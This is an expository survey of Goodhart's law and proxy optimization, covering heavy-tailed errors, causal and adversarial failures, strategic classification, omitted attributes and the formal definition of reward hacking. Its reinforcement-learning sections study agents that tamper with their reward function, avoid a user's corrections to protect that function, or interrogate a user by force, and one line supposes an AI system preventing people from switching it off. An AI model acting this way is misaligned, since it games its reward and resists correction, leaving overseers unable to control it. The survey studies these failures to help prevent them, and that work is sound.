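Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed M is strong evidence of a light-tailed error, so they measured the tails of some reward models. They acknowledge that G and ξ could both have heavy tails that cancel in M, but don't expect this in practice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang take the possibility more seriously. Suppose M has no extreme high values, but some options are catastrophically bad in ways M doesn't reflect. Since ξ = M − G, each catastrophe is a huge positive error, and the upper tail of ξ is essentially the lower tail of G. They call this argument somewhat speculative, because G and ξ would not be independent and their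 theorems would not apply.

Another reason to doubt that M's tail determines the outcome is that selection uses only the order of the options. If a designer replaces M with its logarithm, a power-law tail becomes an exponential one, but the top 1 per cent are the same cases with the same G. Rescaling may help with an optimizer that trades the average of M against a penalty, but it does not help with one that selects. The tail of M is therefore informative only together with an assumption about how the error relates to the goal on the scale used for M.

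Whether an error has a heavy tail also depends on the distribution of options. A proxy may have small errors on pupils' essays and enormous ones on arbitrary strings of text. Strictly speaking, no proxy with a finite range has a heavy tail. An exam marked out of 100 can't have an unbounded error if G is also a percentage, and a language model that reads a limited length of text has a finite number of possible inputs. Kwa and colleagues treat an error as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its actual range. It then matters whether the optimizer gets far enough into that range.

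El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the difficulty with a simulated recommender system. A user's declared taste drifts towards whatever the system has already shown, and the proxy underestimates this drift. They drew 100,000 versions of the algorithm that differed in how strongly they reacted to feedback, and found a correlation of 0.8 between M and G. The highest G was 56,539, but the version with the highest M had a G of 986. The error also seemed to have a heavy tail. They don't regard such a simple example as compelling evidence about real systems, though they suspect that feedback between an algorithm and its users often produces heavy tails.

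Maier and colleagues argue that without a mathematical description of the gap between proxy and goal, nobody can tell in advance where further optimization will start to do harm. From this they draw the strong conclusion that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization. The mathematics supports their premise, since the examples above include proxies with similar correlations for which harm begins at very different points.

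A designer who can measure G with some effort can also draw a large sample of options, rank them by M and measure G only for those near the top. For example, measuring G for the hundred options with the highest M out of a million gives an estimate of the average G at about 13 bits of selection, with no assumption about tails or independence. In the exponential and Pareto example, this would reveal the collapse. But the estimate applies only to selection strengths that sampling can reach, and only to optimizers that find high values of M in the same proportions as random sampling does.

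## Acting on the measure instead of selecting by it

By ranking a random sample by M, a designer can estimate how much G to expect from options that reach a high M on their own, but not what happens to G when someone pushes M up. For example, a basketball club can recruit tall players or put lifts in its current players' shoes. Both raise the average height that its staff record, but only recruiting tall players is likely to help the club win more games.

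### Finding a high score and setting one

Suppose performance G depends only on true height H, so that G = H when both are measured in standard deviations from the average. The club measures players in their shoes, so M = H + L, where L is the height added by lifts. At first nobody wears lifts, so L is zero and M is a perfect proxy. If the club signs players who measure 2, their average G is 2. If it instead takes a random group of players and adds a lift of 2 to everyone's shoes, M averages 2 but G still averages 0.

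The expression E[G | M = 2] covers only the first case, in which we observe M and infer something about its causes. The second case needs a structural causal model, in which an equation computes each variable from its causes and some noise. The notation do(M = m), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, means that we delete the equation for M, fix M at m and leave the other equations alone. Here, each player gets whatever lift brings them to m. Since M has no effect on H, nobody grows, and

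E[G | M = m] = m, while E[G | do(M = m)] = 0.

Causal Goodhart is the gap between these two averages. If the thickness of ordinary shoes has a variance of 0.25 and is unrelated to height, the second average is still 0, but the first falls to 0.8m, which is the regressional effect.

The gap exists for every m above zero, so a causal failure doesn't need strong optimization. Manheim makes this point in his 2019 series *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* with the example of someone who wants as much water in a cup as possible. Overfilling the cup is an extremal failure. Breaking it against a wall while moving it there to catch more water is a causal failure, which can happen when the cup is nearly empty.

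Tests on existing players wouldn't reveal the problem, because the variable that makes the proxy fail, the use of lifts, never varied in that data. Before the club introduces lifts, M and G have a correlation of 1, the error has no tail, and the hundred tallest players out of a million are the best.

The two ways of measuring optimization strength agree when we select by a threshold on M, but they disagree here. Without lifts, about one player in 44 measures 2 or more, so reaching 2 counts as 5.5 bits if we rank outcomes by M. But no player in the baseline wears a lift, so the KL divergence from the baseline is infinite.

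### Which variable the optimizer changes

Not every intervention is wasted. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three, according to which variable the optimizer changes.

- It can set M itself, as a teacher does by altering marks. G stays as it was.
- It can change something that lies between G and M. Suppose pupils who know more write longer answers, and examiners give longer answers higher marks. Teaching everyone to write at length raises marks without adding any knowledge.
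- It can change a shared cause of G and M. This may raise both, but the two will no longer vary together in the same way.

Suppose G and M share a cause X, so that G = X + noise and M = X + separate noise, where X and both noises have variance 1. The correlation between G and M is 0.5. If a school sets X to 3 for every pupil, both G and M rise to 3 on average, but their correlation falls to zero because only the unrelated noises still vary. The school has achieved its goal, though choosing pupils by M would now be no better than choosing at random. This is still a Goodhart effect by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition.

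They also argue that causal failures don't require a mistake about how the world works. In their example, a planner uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, and the windmills slow the wind enough to invalidate the model. Mateusz instead attributes every Goodhart failure to a misunderstanding of the causal relationships involved. On that view, the planner's causal diagram lacked an arrow from windmills to wind speed. Both accounts describe the same events, but Mateusz's identifies an error the planner could correct.

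Finding the missing or mistaken arrow can take a long time. Mateusz gives the example of the amyloid plaques found in Alzheimer's disease. Researchers long suspected that the plaques helped cause the disease, so they tried to develop drugs against them. If the plaques are only a symptom, removing them may not change the disease.

Prediction can go wrong for the same reason. In the 2025 workshop paper *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi conclude that a model that learns without taking the causal structure into account ends up with a proxy that diverges from the true goal. They distinguish three structures in which this happens, one of which is the familiar case of a confounding factor.

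### Selection and control

Causal failures depend on what the optimizer can do. In *Selection vs Control*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski divides optimizers into two groups. A selection process can produce any option, score it and then try another, and only its final output matters. His main example is simulated annealing, a search method that might try many sets of neural network weights before settling on a good one. The quality of each set doesn't depend on which sets came before.

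A control process follows only one path and can't go back. A heat-seeking missile uses its sensors to steer, and each adjustment affects both where it ends up and what it can still do. Having only one path makes a control process's optimization power harder to define. We can compare the output of simulated annealing with a randomly chosen set of weights, but any comparison for the missile depends on what we assume it would otherwise have done.

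Many systems combine selection and control. A chess program controls a game, because it can't take back a move, but it picks each move by searching through possible continuations. Engineers may also find a controller by selection, for example by training a neural network in a physics simulator before letting it move a real robot.

Demski doubts that the line is sharp, and finds a problem with each definition he tries.

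- Selection might require perfect feedback on each option. But stochastic gradient descent, which he counts as selection, gets imperfect feedback, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller.
- Selection might require that earlier choices leave later options unchanged. But this is also true of a multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler repeatedly picks among slot machines with fixed, unknown odds. Demski counts the bandit as control because the gambler keeps the result of every pull.
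- Selection might be offline, meaning that only the end result matters, while control is online, so every result along the way matters. He likes this definition best, but natural selection seems more online than offline, and he is sure that it is selection.

He ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system, and says he is still somewhat confused about them. Manheim puts gradient descent somewhere between the two because it moves through the space of options step by step, but he regards nearly all of its applications as selection.

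The distinction is not sharp, but it explains why the results on noise and heavy tails needed no causal assumptions. Those results concern regressional and extremal failures, which filtering alone can produce.

A commenter on Manheim's series tentatively proposed applying Goodhart's law only to selection, except perhaps in the causal case. The commenter argued that a selection process has an explicit proxy that we can compare with the true goal, whereas a controller's aim is usually our interpretation of its behaviour. The commenter soon weakened this to the claim that the four mechanisms are harder to apply to controllers. Reinforcement learning was already an exception to the original argument, because an agent that learns from rewards has an explicit proxy and also acts on the world.

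Selection can also have side effects that change what is being sampled. Engineers launch test rockets to compare designs, but Manheim points out that enough launches could leave debris in orbit that endangers later tests.

### When another agent responds

An adversarial failure needs a second agent, but that agent might only select. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a model in which an agent filters the options before a regulator chooses among them by M = G + ξ. The agent knows the regulator's rule, has its own goal, W, and favours options with a high value of W · ξ.

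For example, suppose an agency draws up a shortlist of players for a club. The agency knows ξ, the amount by which each player's measurement overstates how good they are, and W, the commission it would earn on the player, relative to the average. Suppose also that G, ξ and W are independent standard Gaussians, and that the agency keeps only players for whom W · ξ is above 1, which is about one in ten. The product is high when W and ξ are both well above zero or both well below it. These two cases are equally likely, so the average commission across the shortlist is still 0, and the club would see nothing alarming in that average.

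The club then signs a shortlisted player who measures 2. A high M nearly always comes with a positive error, and on this shortlist a positive error always comes with a high commission. Direct calculation gives

| | G of the player signed | W of the player signed |
|---|---|---|
| No shortlist | 1.0 | 0 |
| Agency's shortlist | 0.5 | 1.3 |

The club loses half the expected G because the agency's filter favours players with large errors. Neither side has changed any player, so this is an adversarial failure without intervention.

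In other cases the regulator gives people a reason to act. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story about colonial India in which British authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward. In their model, a regulator rewards people for raising M, and people find a cause of M that was previously constant or unobserved, such as cobra farms or shoe lifts. If the cause was constant before the reward, earlier data can't show how far people can raise M by changing it.

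### Rewarding people for improving

People can also respond to a measure in the way its designer hoped. A pupil who wants a higher mark might learn more of the syllabus. Strategic classification is the study of how people change in response to a rule that judges them. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) uses causal models to distinguish improvement from gaming.

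In their framework, each person picks the change that maximizes their score under the rule minus the cost of making the change. The score is the proxy M, and G is the quality the designer cares about. A rule incentivizes improvement if the average G rises after everyone has responded. Otherwise, it incentivizes gaming.

For example, a software company might prefer applicants who have contributed more to open-source projects. This rule improves applicants' skill if contributing makes people better programmers, but it only produces more contributions if the link exists because skilled programmers tend to contribute more. In either case, contributions and skill will be correlated in the company's existing records.

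It may seem that a designer can prevent gaming by scoring people only on things that cause G. Miller and colleagues give a counterexample in which a rule uses a feature with no effect on G and still causes improvement. We can restate it for a school where study X increases knowledge G, and knowledge increases the exam mark M:

X = noise, G = X + noise, M = G + noise.

The school rewards only the mark. A pupil chooses to raise study by a and the mark by b in total, at a cost of

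½ · (a² + 2s·a·b + (1 + s²)·b²).

The number s describes how study affects the cost of a higher mark. It is negative if studying makes a higher mark cheaper to obtain, and positive if studying takes time away from practising exam technique. The pupil's net benefit is b minus the cost. Setting its derivatives to zero gives a + s·b = 0 and s·a + (1 + s²)·b = 1, so b = 1 and a = −s. The mark always rises by 1, while the change in knowledge depends on s:

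- with s = −0.5, knowledge rises by 0.5;
- with s = 0, it stays the same;
- with s = 0.5, it falls by 0.5.

When s is −0.5, raising the mark by 1 costs a pupil 0.625 without studying, but 0.5 if the pupil also studies. The school gets more knowledge only because the lower-cost way to a higher mark includes some study. To predict this, the school would need to know pupils' costs as well as the causal graph.

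The paper's main theorem shows that anyone who can reliably design good incentives can also work out what causes what. Suppose we know which variables are directly linked but not which way the causation runs. We can work out the direction if we have a procedure that takes any goal and any cost function, and either returns a rule that improves the goal or reports that none exists.

To find the direction of the causal link between two variables, A and B, we name B as the goal and choose costs that make A free to change and everything else too expensive to change. If A causes B, rewarding people for changing A can improve B, so the procedure returns a rule that does this. If B causes A, changing A does nothing to B, and the procedure reports failure. Repeating this for each link gives the direction of every arrow in the graph.

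The proof assumes that for every arrow, some change to the cause raises the average of the effect. Miller and colleagues show that this assumption holds for a broad class of models in which each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. It can fail in other models, for example if the effect is the cause multiplied by a random number that averages zero.

The theorem holds even if people don't find their best response, as long as they get at least some fixed fraction of the highest net benefit available, however small that fraction is. It doesn't depend on how they find their response or how the designer's procedure works.

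Observational data usually can't determine the direction of every causal arrow, so a procedure like this must use other causal knowledge. Experiments can often supply that knowledge, and Miller and colleagues don't claim that it is hard to get. The theorem also applies only to a procedure that works for every goal and every cost function, so a school with a single exam might by luck find a rule that improves learning.

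Later work questions how neatly causes divide into useful and useless ones. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) sorts variables into causal, non-causal and unobserved, and develops a learning algorithm for cases where changing one's features can also change the true outcome. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) argues that people often can't change an observable feature directly, and instead change something unobserved that affects it. An exam mark can rise because a pupil studied or copied from a neighbour, so the same rise may be improvement for one pupil and gaming for another.

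### When a selected system can change its own reward

Developers who train an AI system by reinforcement learning select for policies that earn more reward. But each policy acts on the world, which includes the computer that calculates the reward. The developers can therefore end up with a policy that interferes with the measure, even if they never do so themselves.

Suppose nearly every policy has a reward M equal to its true value G, which is standard Gaussian. One policy in 100,000 alters the reward calculation, which gives it an M of 10, while its G averages 0. If developers draw policies at random and keep the one with the highest M, the results are

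| Policies drawn | Chance that the chosen one tampers | Average G |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 3.2 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | about 0 |

This looks like an extremal failure, caused by an error that is nearly always zero and occasionally enormous. Results about selection therefore still apply when a system can intervene, if we treat whole policies as the options. The developers would then need to know how common tampering is among the policies they might select. A directed search could find policies that tamper much sooner than random draws do.

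In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) study the incentive to tamper rather than how often tampering happens. They use causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that mark some nodes as the agent's decisions and others as the rewards it maximizes. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and doing so would increase its observed reward. Even an extremely capable agent can have such a goal only if the event lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. The existence of a path doesn't guarantee that the agent has the goal, so a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't establish one.

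Normally, an agent's action changes the state of the world, and the reward function computes a reward from that state. If the agent can alter the reward function, it can also affect later rewards that way. Both methods can raise M, but the designers' goal G depends on the state of the world and rarely on the stored reward function.

Everitt and colleagues call this reward function tampering. They distinguish it from corrupting the reward function's input, and from gaming, in which an agent exploits a badly written reward function without interfering with it. Whether an action counts as tampering depends on which part of the environment the designers regard as the reward function, and on what they assume the agent will leave alone.

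Their running example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want it to earn +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock. Its reward function starts out rewarding rocks instead, and the user corrects this if the agent passes the user. The agent can also switch the sign of either reward by stepping on a tile. An agent that maximizes observed reward makes both rewards positive and pushes every rock and diamond into the goal area. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, M is 2 and G is 0.

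One solution, which Everitt and colleagues credit to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to make the agent judge future states by its current reward function. It then gains nothing from a later function that gives higher rewards for the same states. Its behaviour still depends on how it expects to act after its reward function changes. If it plans for the possibility that a new function may redirect its later actions, it has a reason to protect the current one, so in the grid it avoids the user and collects rocks. If it plans as though its current function will guide all its later actions, it doesn't avoid the user, and it collects diamonds as intended.

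Another solution is to treat the user's corrections as evidence about a fixed, intended reward function that the agent can't change. Under the paper's assumptions, the only remaining incentive is to make this evidence more informative. That is usually desirable, but it could lead an agent to interrogate the user by force. Designers also have to specify how the evidence relates to the intended rewards, because the agent never observes those rewards and so can't learn the relationship from them.

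These conclusions hold for agents of any capability, but only if the arrows in the diagram are correct. If other people can see an agent's reward function, for example, the agent might change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. The diagrams also assume that the agent learns while acting in the environment that computes its reward. Everitt and colleagues expect many of the results to hold in some form for agents that gather data and learn in separate phases, but they leave the details to later work.

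The learning algorithm may still affect which diagram applies. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some versions of the reinforcement learning algorithm SARSA may produce agents that plan for changes to their reward function, while Q-learning, another such algorithm, may produce agents that ignore them. In the grid, this difference determines whether the agent collects rocks or diamonds.

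## Optimizing an objective that leaves something out

A proxy can also fail when its designers measure it exactly and nobody tampers with it. A school judged only on its exam results may cut music, sport and lunch breaks to make more time for revision. The marks are accurate, but they leave out other things that parents and teachers want.

### Many attributes and one budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the state of the world by L numbers called attributes, each measuring something the designer wants more of. The true goal G depends on all L attributes, but the proxy M depends on only J < L of them. Both functions are continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute they depend on. The attributes missing from M are called unmentioned.

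Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Increasing any attribute therefore uses up resources, and decreasing it frees some. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

The optimizer is a black box that moves the world along a continuous path of possible states. The designer knows only that M eventually gets arbitrarily close to its supremum, the least upper bound on its value across all possible states. If M has no upper bound, it grows without limit. The model does not specify which path the optimizer takes or how fast it moves.

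In one of the paper's examples, a company ranks posts for its users and cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. G is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, a cap that represents the users' limited attention. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the company includes only ad revenue and engagement quality in M.

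Suppose M is the sum of ad revenue and engagement, the four attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and none can fall below 0. G starts at 16. M is highest when ad revenue and engagement are both √50, or about 7.1. Diversity and well-being are then 0, so G falls to about 14.1. The highest possible G is 20, with every attribute at 5.

### Why the unmentioned attributes end at their lower bounds

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the state converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lower bound. To see why, suppose some unmentioned attribute k is still above its lower bound in the final state.

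1. Lower k slightly. M doesn't depend on k, so M stays the same.
2. C rises strictly with k, so lowering k frees some resources.
3. C is continuous, so the freed resources are enough for a small increase in some mentioned attribute j.
4. M rises strictly with j, so the new state is possible and has a higher M than the final state.

But the final state must have the highest M of any possible state, because the optimizer approaches the supremum and M is continuous. This is a contradiction, so no unmentioned attribute can end above its lower bound.

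The error in this model comes from what the objective leaves out, not from noise. In the ranking example, ξ = M − G is minus the sum of diversity and well-being. The optimizer drives both as low as they can go, which makes the error as large as possible.

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) uses the same model to study when maximizing a proxy does harm. Neth points out that the proof never requires G to rise with the mentioned attributes, so the theorem also covers a proxy that designers chose only because it correlated with their goal. If the goal G is x and the proxy M is y, the optimizer pushes x to its lower bound, however closely x and y were correlated beforehand.

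The proof requires C to rise with every attribute. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer complained that the results depended heavily on such assumptions and that the paper barely discussed them. This assumption means that every attribute competes with every other for resources in every state. But a farm that maximizes its harvests over many years may need healthy soil, in which case running down the soil wouldn't free any resources for larger harvests. An optimizer may preserve or even increase an attribute that its objective omits if that attribute helps produce one that the objective includes.

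### When the loss has no limit

An attribute at its lower bound may not be a disaster, since the bound might be quite high. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the condition under which the loss can be as large as we like. The condition is that, for every level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and a G of at least u is compact, ignoring the lower bounds. In this setting, a set is compact if it includes its boundary and doesn't extend without limit in any direction. So if we go far enough in any direction, we either run out of resources or push G below u.

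They prove that this condition holds if and only if, for every level u, every proxy of the kind described and every unmentioned attribute k, optimization eventually brings G down to u or lower, provided k's lower bound is low enough.

Compactness leads to unlimited loss. For any level u, the states with a G of at least u form a compact set, so the continuous function M has a maximum on that set. From the state that reaches this maximum, the optimizer can raise M further by lowering k and raising a mentioned attribute, if k's lower bound leaves room. In that case, if M converges to its supremum, it eventually stays above the old maximum, and every state with an M that high has a G below u.

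For the converse, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume the set is unbounded for some u and construct a proxy and a path on which M rises to its supremum while G keeps returning to u or higher.

The paper applies the theorem to the ranking example, but the example doesn't quite fit. Negative numbers have positive squares, so pushing well-being below 0 would use up attention instead of freeing it. Even if the bounds were much lower, an optimizer of M would leave diversity and well-being at 0, and G would still end at 14.1.

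### An example with two attributes

Neth illustrates the model with two attributes, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. The constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each further unit of an attribute uses up twice as much of the 20 as the one before. The true goal is G = x + y, the proxy is M = x, and both attributes have a lower bound of 0. G reaches its maximum of 6.64 at x = y = 3.32.

The proxy is highest when y is 0 and 2ˣ is 19, so x and G both end at log₂ 19, or about 4.25. G therefore falls from 6 if the optimization starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 if it starts at (2, 2).

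If we lower the bound on y to −10, the optimizer lowers y to −10. There, 2ʸ is about 0.001, so x can rise to 4.32. Lowering y by ten units raises x by 0.07, and G ends at −5.68. The table gives the result for several lower bounds on y.

| Lower bound on y | Final x | Final G | Change from (3, 3) | Change from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 0 | +2.00 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | −1.75 | +0.25 |
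| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 | −2.71 | −0.71 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 | −11.68 | −9.68 |

The compactness condition holds in every row because it ignores the lower bounds. Neth therefore considers it too weak to explain why proxies fail. The condition implies that optimization would do harm if some lower bound were low enough, but the actual bound may be high enough to prevent any loss.

Neth also considers the condition too strong, because it excludes every goal with a worst possible value. If G can't fall below some number, we can take that number as u. G is then at least u in every state, so the set in question contains every state that satisfies C(s) ≤ 0. That set isn't compact, because the attributes can fall without limit and still satisfy the constraint.

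For example, we could replace x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks all states in the same order, and the optimizer takes the same path. With a lower bound of −10, G falls from 0.998 at (3, 3) to 0.003, nearly its worst possible value, but the compactness condition fails.

The theorem could hardly cover such goals, because the loss on a goal with a worst value is always limited. Neth's objection is stronger against using compactness to explain proxy failure in general, because a general explanation should also cover large but limited losses.

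When compactness fails, some proxies may still be harmful. Suppose the constraint is x + y ≤ 5 and G is x + 2y. Neth notes that compactness fails here, because giving up x for an equal amount of y always raises G. He also notes that the proxy y is harmless, because y and G are highest in the same state. But the proxy x is harmful. If y can fall no lower than −10, maximizing x leaves x at 15 and G at −5, and G would end up lower still if y could fall further.

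### Two balance conditions

Neth proposes two other conditions that leave the lower bounds unchanged. One, Minimal Balance, holds if every possible state that maximizes G has at least one unmentioned attribute above its lower bound. The proxy's optimum has every unmentioned attribute at its lower bound, so under this condition it can't maximize G.

Optimizing the proxy can still be better than doing nothing when Minimal Balance holds. In the two-attribute example with lower bounds of 0, the condition holds whether we start at (3, 3) or (2, 2), since the best state has y = 3.32. From (2, 2), however, optimizing the proxy raises G.

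Actual Balance holds if some unmentioned attribute starts above its lower bound, and every possible state with that attribute at its lower bound has a lower G than the starting state. The proxy's optimum is one of those states, so G must end lower than it began. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), because no state with y = 0 has a G above 4.25, but it fails from (2, 2).

The conditions also differ in how precisely we need to define G. Compactness requires a scale like temperature, where the sizes of differences are meaningful and only the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, and Minimal Balance requires only that we can identify the best states.

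| Condition | What optimizing the proxy does | Changes to G that preserve the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | takes G below any given level, if lower bounds are low enough | multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant |
| Minimal Balance | misses the best possible state | any that keep the same best states |
| Actual Balance | leaves G lower than at the start | any that keep the order of states |

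The balance conditions are easy to combine with the theorem about lower bounds, but much of the conclusion is already in the premise. Accepting Actual Balance means accepting that no gain elsewhere could make up for the complete loss of some unmentioned attribute. In Neth's example, a department maximizes its number of publications, and it seems plausible that no number of papers could compensate for reducing their significance to the minimum. The condition would probably fail for a minor attribute, such as the quality of the department's coffee.

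### How much the proxy costs

Designers can sometimes measure G properly, but doing so takes resources. Neth defines ideal proxy loss as the highest possible G minus G at the proxy's optimum, and actual proxy loss as G at the starting state minus G at the proxy's optimum. With lower bounds of 0, the ideal loss in the example is 2.40. The actual loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 (a gain) from (2, 2). Working out G and maximizing it directly is better than using the proxy if the resources required are worth less than 2.40 units of G.

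*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) gives an upper bound on ideal proxy loss for any set of options, any goal and any proxy. When the maxima exist, it simplifies to

ideal proxy loss ≤ (max G − max M) + max ξ.

This follows from the definition of the error. The option with the highest M has a G equal to max M minus its error, and that error is at most max ξ. In the example with y bounded at −10, the right-hand side is (6.64 − 4.32) + 10 = 12.32. The true loss is 6.64 − (−5.68), which is also 12.32. The two are equal because the error is −y, so the optimizer ends where the error is largest. A rule that stops y from falling below some level therefore reduces the loss, even if M still ignores y.

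### The path to the proxy's optimum

These theorems describe only where the optimizer ends up, so a designer can't use them to determine when harm begins. Three paths from (2, 2) to the proxy's optimum at (4.25, 0), with lower bounds of 0, illustrate this.

- The optimizer first raises x to 4 without touching y, which takes G from 4 to 6. It then trades y for the last 0.25 of x, and G falls to 4.25.
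- It moves in a straight line, and G climbs slowly from 4 to 4.25.
- It first runs y down to 0 while barely raising x, which takes G to about 2. It then raises x, and G recovers to 4.25.

The theorems apply to all three paths. On the first path, the optimizer makes 89 per cent of its total gain in M before G starts to fall. On the third, G falls from the start. Neth notes that any conclusion about the short run would need further assumptions about the optimizer's path.

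The theorems also assume that the optimizer reaches the supremum, and falling slightly short of it can make a large difference to G. Suppose the lower bound on y is again −10, and the optimizer starts from (2, 2) and never gives up more y than it needs to. G is then 3.5 when M is at 99 per cent of its maximum, 0.3 at 99.9 per cent, and −5.7 at the maximum, so most of the damage happens in the last 1 per cent. A wasteful optimizer could do the same damage much earlier by running y down before it needs the resources.

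### Proxies that mention everything

Adding the missing attributes to M may not be enough if M gives them the wrong weights. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that rise with every attribute in G but trade them off differently. Their definition of an optimizer, like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, does not specify how it optimizes. The optimizer starts from a probability distribution over states, and a number k represents the optimizer's power. As k grows, the average of M never falls, and in the limit all the probability is on states where M is close to its supremum.

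Their result concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. Suppose the possible combinations of attributes are bounded. Then there is a proxy of this kind that takes the average of G to η or below in the limit, whichever optimizer the designer uses, if and only if some state on the frontier has a G of η or less.

In the paper's example of a restaurant's AI system, the number of meals served and customer satisfaction both matter. For some proxies that increase with both, the plan that scores highest is still to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

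Changing Neth's proxy to x + 0.05y shows how much the weights matter. When y can't fall below 0, the optimizer still ends at (4.25, 0), the same point as when M leaves y out. But when the bound is −10, y stops at −0.07 and G ends at 4.18, compared with −5.68 when M leaves y out. The optimizer would push y all the way to −10 only if y's weight were below about 1/20,000.

This protection comes from the shape of the constraint. Under 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, the lower y is, the less x can gain from lowering it further, so even with a small weight on y, lowering y eventually reduces the proxy. Under x + y ≤ 5, lowering y by one unit always lets x rise by one unit. With the proxy x + 0.9y, the optimizer therefore lowers y to its lower bound, just as it would with no weight on y.

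Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that harmful proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. To estimate how likely this is, we would need a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce. They also find that G can reach its lowest possible value this way only if the set of possible states has an unusual shape. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* has a theorem on how much information a designer would need to supply to exclude harmful proxies.

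### Changing the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main remedy is for the designer to check the state of the world at regular intervals, and each time keep the proxy M, replace it or switch the optimizer off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because between two checks the optimizer might destroy a huge amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in M. The only way to guarantee no loss is to switch the optimizer off immediately.

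They therefore add the assumption that the optimizer is efficient, which means that it lowers an unmentioned attribute only when it needs the resources to raise M. The designer can then choose what to mention by sensitivity. The sensitivity of attribute i is

(∂G/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

or roughly how much G rises for each unit of resources spent on that attribute. Suppose M contains the J attributes with the highest sensitivities and values them as G does when the others stay at their current levels. Then any efficient increase in M also increases G, as long as the state doesn't move too far. This is because the optimizer takes resources from attributes that give a low return and spends them on attributes that give a high one. The designer has to revise M before the state moves too far, so the optimizer mustn't change the world faster than the designer can respond.

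In Neth's example, the sensitivity of x is 1/(2ˣ · ln 2), and likewise for y. At the starting point (2, 4), which uses up all the resources, the sensitivities are 0.36 for x and 0.09 for y, so x is the right proxy. The optimizer lowers y to raise x, and G climbs from 6 to 6.64 at x = y = 3.32. The sensitivities are equal there, so the designer should stop the optimizer. If it continues with the same proxy and the lower bound on y is 0, G falls back to 6 when x reaches 4 and ends at 4.25.

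With more attributes, this method can get stuck before it reaches the best possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a designer can always reach that state by making M depend on the most and the least sensitive attributes, provided the optimizer holds all the others constant. In the ranking example, the attributes with the lowest values have the highest sensitivity. Starting from 1, 1, 7 and 7, the designer could first make M depend on ad revenue and diversity. Their squares add up to 50, so the best split is 5 and 5, and G rises from 16 to 18. In the next round, the designer makes M depend on engagement and well-being, and G reaches its maximum of 20.

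Neth objects that this requires designers to measure what they couldn't measure in the first place. Any attribute might eventually have to go into the proxy, so the designer must be able to measure all of them. The sensitivities also depend on G, and a designer who could measure G wouldn't need a proxy. A reviewer made the same objection in 2020.

The objection is weaker when M contains a single attribute. The designer then needs to know only which attribute currently gives the highest return on resources and when another overtakes it, and doesn't need to know G exactly. But the designer must still be able to judge the return on every attribute, including those that are hard to measure.

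Holding unmentioned attributes constant has two further problems. The designer may not know what they are, and the reviewer pointed out that some of them should change. For example, if a growing tree's height is an unmentioned attribute, the optimizer must keep cutting the tree back to hold its height constant.

### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's fallback, chill optimization, requires less information, because the designer needs to know only whether things are getting better or worse. The designer builds the best proxy available, optimizes it until G begins to fall, then looks for a better proxy and tries again. This doesn't guarantee reaching the best state, or any improvement at all. On the first of the three paths from (2, 2), the designer would stop at (4, 2), where G is 6. On the third, G falls immediately, so the designer would stop without any gain. Neth compares the rule to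 early stopping in reinforcement learning, where researchers have proved a version of it.

It may be hard to tell even whether G is rising or falling if G depends on attributes that nobody can measure. The effects of optimization may appear late, or G may fall for an unrelated reason, such as a natural disaster. An institution may have legal reasons to continue, and an AI system may prevent people from switching it off. Neth considers this last problem easier to solve than finding the right proxy for every state.

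A designer who watches only M may see a small, steady improvement while G falls sharply. For example, with a lower bound of −10, an efficient optimizer that starts from (2, 2) raises x from 4 to 4.32 while G falls from 6 to −5.68.

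## The theorem that almost every proxy reward can be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy M unhackable if no change that raises M can lower G. A designer who can see M but not G would be safe with such a proxy. The paper proves that unhackable proxies hardly exist unless the designer severely restricts the available policies.

Write M(π) for the expected proxy return of a policy π, and G(π) for its expected true return. The proxy is hackable if the available policies include some π and π′ with

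M(π′) > M(π) and G(π′) < G(π).

Otherwise it is unhackable. Ties don't count, so a change that raises M and leaves G alone is allowed.
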